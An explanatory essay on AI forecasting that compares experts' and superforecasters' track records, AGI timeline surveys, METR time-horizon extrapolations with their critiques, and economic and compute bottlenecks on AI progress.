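The Forecasting Research Institute compared outsiders with specialists in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

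By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
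| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but still poorly. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, with an event that happened counted as 1, so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the experts score (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results are also closer to one surprise than to four, because they all depended on how fast language models improved.

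By contrast, both groups expected too much progress on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

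Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot but did not beat assuming the trend continues. The questions somewhat favored these rules, since many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a funder with no better information should probably start from the trend and ask a critic for specific reasons why it will change.

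The tournament cannot show whose long-range dates to trust, because participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks later in the century. One of the next AI questions to resolve is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

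### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked when more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the system has to be on sale and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
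- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039, so 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because each figure is a median of separate answers.

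The milestone is also very demanding. It covers every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one AI can do. It includes a price limit, so AI must be affordable as well as capable. AI could do most office work years before the panel agreed that AGI existed. A company that promises "AGI" sooner may disagree with the panel less than the dates suggest if it uses an easier definition.

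In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts, but by 2026 their median dates were slightly earlier. They expected a model to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. The experts' median forecast for the longest tasks a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

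### Time horizons

These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is an insider in its knowledge of the models, though it doesn't sell them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. To find a horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

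P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

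A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

At 3.6 months each, that takes nine to ten months, which gives a date of about September 2027. The table shows how changing one assumption moves the date.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.6 | 9.5 | September 2027 |
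| True horizon is 2.3 times longer | 1.4 | 5.1 | April 2027 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 3.8 | 13.8 | January 2028 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 2.6 | 18.4 | June 2028 |
| Model must succeed 80% of the time | 5.6 | 20.3 | July 2028 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by about that factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

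The seven-month doubling time is the 2019 to 2025 average from METR's first study. The last row of the table assumes the 80% horizon stays at one-eighth of the 50% horizon. That was roughly the ratio in spring 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The same curve implies a model with a 27-hour horizon should already complete nearly a quarter of month-long tasks, so reaching a month-long horizon would not be a sudden change.

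METR has acknowledged weaknesses in the measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks were included.

The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so models crossed that range easily and their time horizons rose quickly. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling of human time adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes therefore overstates progress compared with a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This effect doesn't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then.

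### Tidy tasks and real research

The extrapolation applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people widely share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. That conclusion needs evidence from other kinds of work.

Some of the evidence is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up in AI progress to the reasoning models of 2024 and warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Developers improve these models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can check the answers quickly. METR's November update included some hard-to-verify tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models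 designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured the company's agents on its own researchers' work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. The 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon on this work at a little under three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure.

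A ninefold gap delays the extrapolated date for a working-month horizon by only about 11 months, from September 2027 to August 2028. Going from three hours to a working month takes 5.8 doublings, or about 21 months at METR's pace. The delay would be much longer if horizons on real work were also growing more slowly.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations of METR's chart are too high, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. His extrapolation of the time horizon at 80% success for the best models of early September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models, and even then one of the two figures is reconstructed from another index of capability. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly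 from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam discusses several replies, including that some of the tasks may be impossible, which could badly distort the result. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate. But Naam has identified the number that matters most for the date, the doubling time on ordinary work.

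### Slow adoption and small gains

Economists have mostly objected to forecasts of rapid economic change. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years is the best-known example.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more optimistic but still far from Silicon Valley's forecasts. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai by 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Furman expected labour productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, and rejected talk of 10%. An extra percentage point a year adds up:

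(1.025 / 1.015)¹⁰ ≈ 1.10

After ten years, productivity would be about 10% higher than otherwise. If AI accounts for the whole difference, its effect is roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate, although the two economists measure productivity slightly differently. They agree that the gains will fall far short of explosive growth, but their estimates differ enough to change a government's budget.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity so far "debatable and not large". He also calculates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. These figures measure the effect of spending on buildings and equipment, not what AI can do, and they are small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment.

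Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes.

History gives a reason to expect a delay. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, used the example of electric motors. Factories had been built around one large central engine that drove every machine through belts, and electricity made a better kind of factory possible only once owners were willing to redesign the building. Furman sees something similar now, with perhaps 10% of firms having worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, while most have not really started. Some firms are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to experiment with it.

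All of this concerns deployment and economic effects. Furman says firms use only a small fraction of what existing models can do, which would also be true of very capable models. Slow adoption could delay more capable models only indirectly, if disappointed investors stopped funding them.

### Research, chips and power

Some bottlenecks would slow capability itself. One is research. AI companies expect their models to speed up the work of building better models, but the whole process can go only as fast as its slower parts allow. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

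S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 2.5 times, because people would still have to choose directions and wait for experiments to run.

METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, the fixed 40% in the example above is too pessimistic, because AI will take over more of the remaining work. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October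 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR was also unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

Money, chips and electricity also limit growth in computing. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 20% in three years, more than investors could finance. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports projected spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Spending can therefore rise further but cannot keep doubling, so most later growth in computing will have to come from better chips and more efficient methods.

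The arithmetic for electricity is similar. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of US electricity. Ten would need 2%, which power companies can probably supply with some years' notice, but a hundred would need 20%, which would mean rebuilding much of the grid. Carollo and colleagues also found that the boom had already pushed up the price of memory chips.

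Such a shortage would probably affect deployment first, since a company with too few chips can keep them for research and sell less to customers. If it reached research and halved the pace of progress, the month-long horizon would arrive about nine or ten months later. The delay would be longer for more distant milestones. A horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings away, so halving the pace would move it from about October 2028 to August 2030.

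| Argument | What it would delay | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research (Naam, 2026) | Capability on untidy work | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours | Upheld |
| Capability on real work is growing much more slowly (Naam, 2026) | Capability on untidy work | Four months of data from one company | Open |
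| Human judgment and experiments limit research | Capability | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic; most evidence redacted | Open |
| Chips and power run short | Deployment, then capability | Memory prices are up; time horizons still double every 3.6 months | Open |
| Firms adopt AI slowly (Furman, Rinehart) | Deployment | Most firms use it little | Upheld |
| Productivity gains over ten years will be tiny (Acemoglu, 2024) | Economic effect | Small so far; due in 2034 | Open |

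### Hopeful insiders and late outsiders

Insiders have several reasons to expect too much too soon. They work on the tasks that AI does best, and many are raising money. They also sometimes assess their own progress. In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its figures showed the agents failing more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Both statements can be true, since the first requires only that the agents complete some long tasks, but the second is far more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on them.

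Some insiders' short-range forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that AI task horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Horizons fell short of that, although they were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical average of about 210.

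A different problem for outsiders is that their evidence goes out of date. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month-old study describes models with less than a third of the current horizon, and a two-year-old study describes models with about a hundredth of it. Acemoglu relied on trials of early tools, and Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026. Their findings may be correct about the economy at the time but still be a poor guide to what the next models can do.

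Specialists' forecasts also lag behind AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous mathematics problems. Spread evenly over 15 years, that chance is about 6% a year, and the proof came within roughly a year of the paper. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it fits the tournament's pattern of experts expecting mathematical milestones too late.

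Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours METR measured in November was close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as training by trial and error took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown has appeared yet.

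OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If METR's trend continues, AI agents should reach a month-long time horizon on checkable tasks about six months before that, but OpenAI's agents would still be some months away from reaching it on the company's own research tasks.
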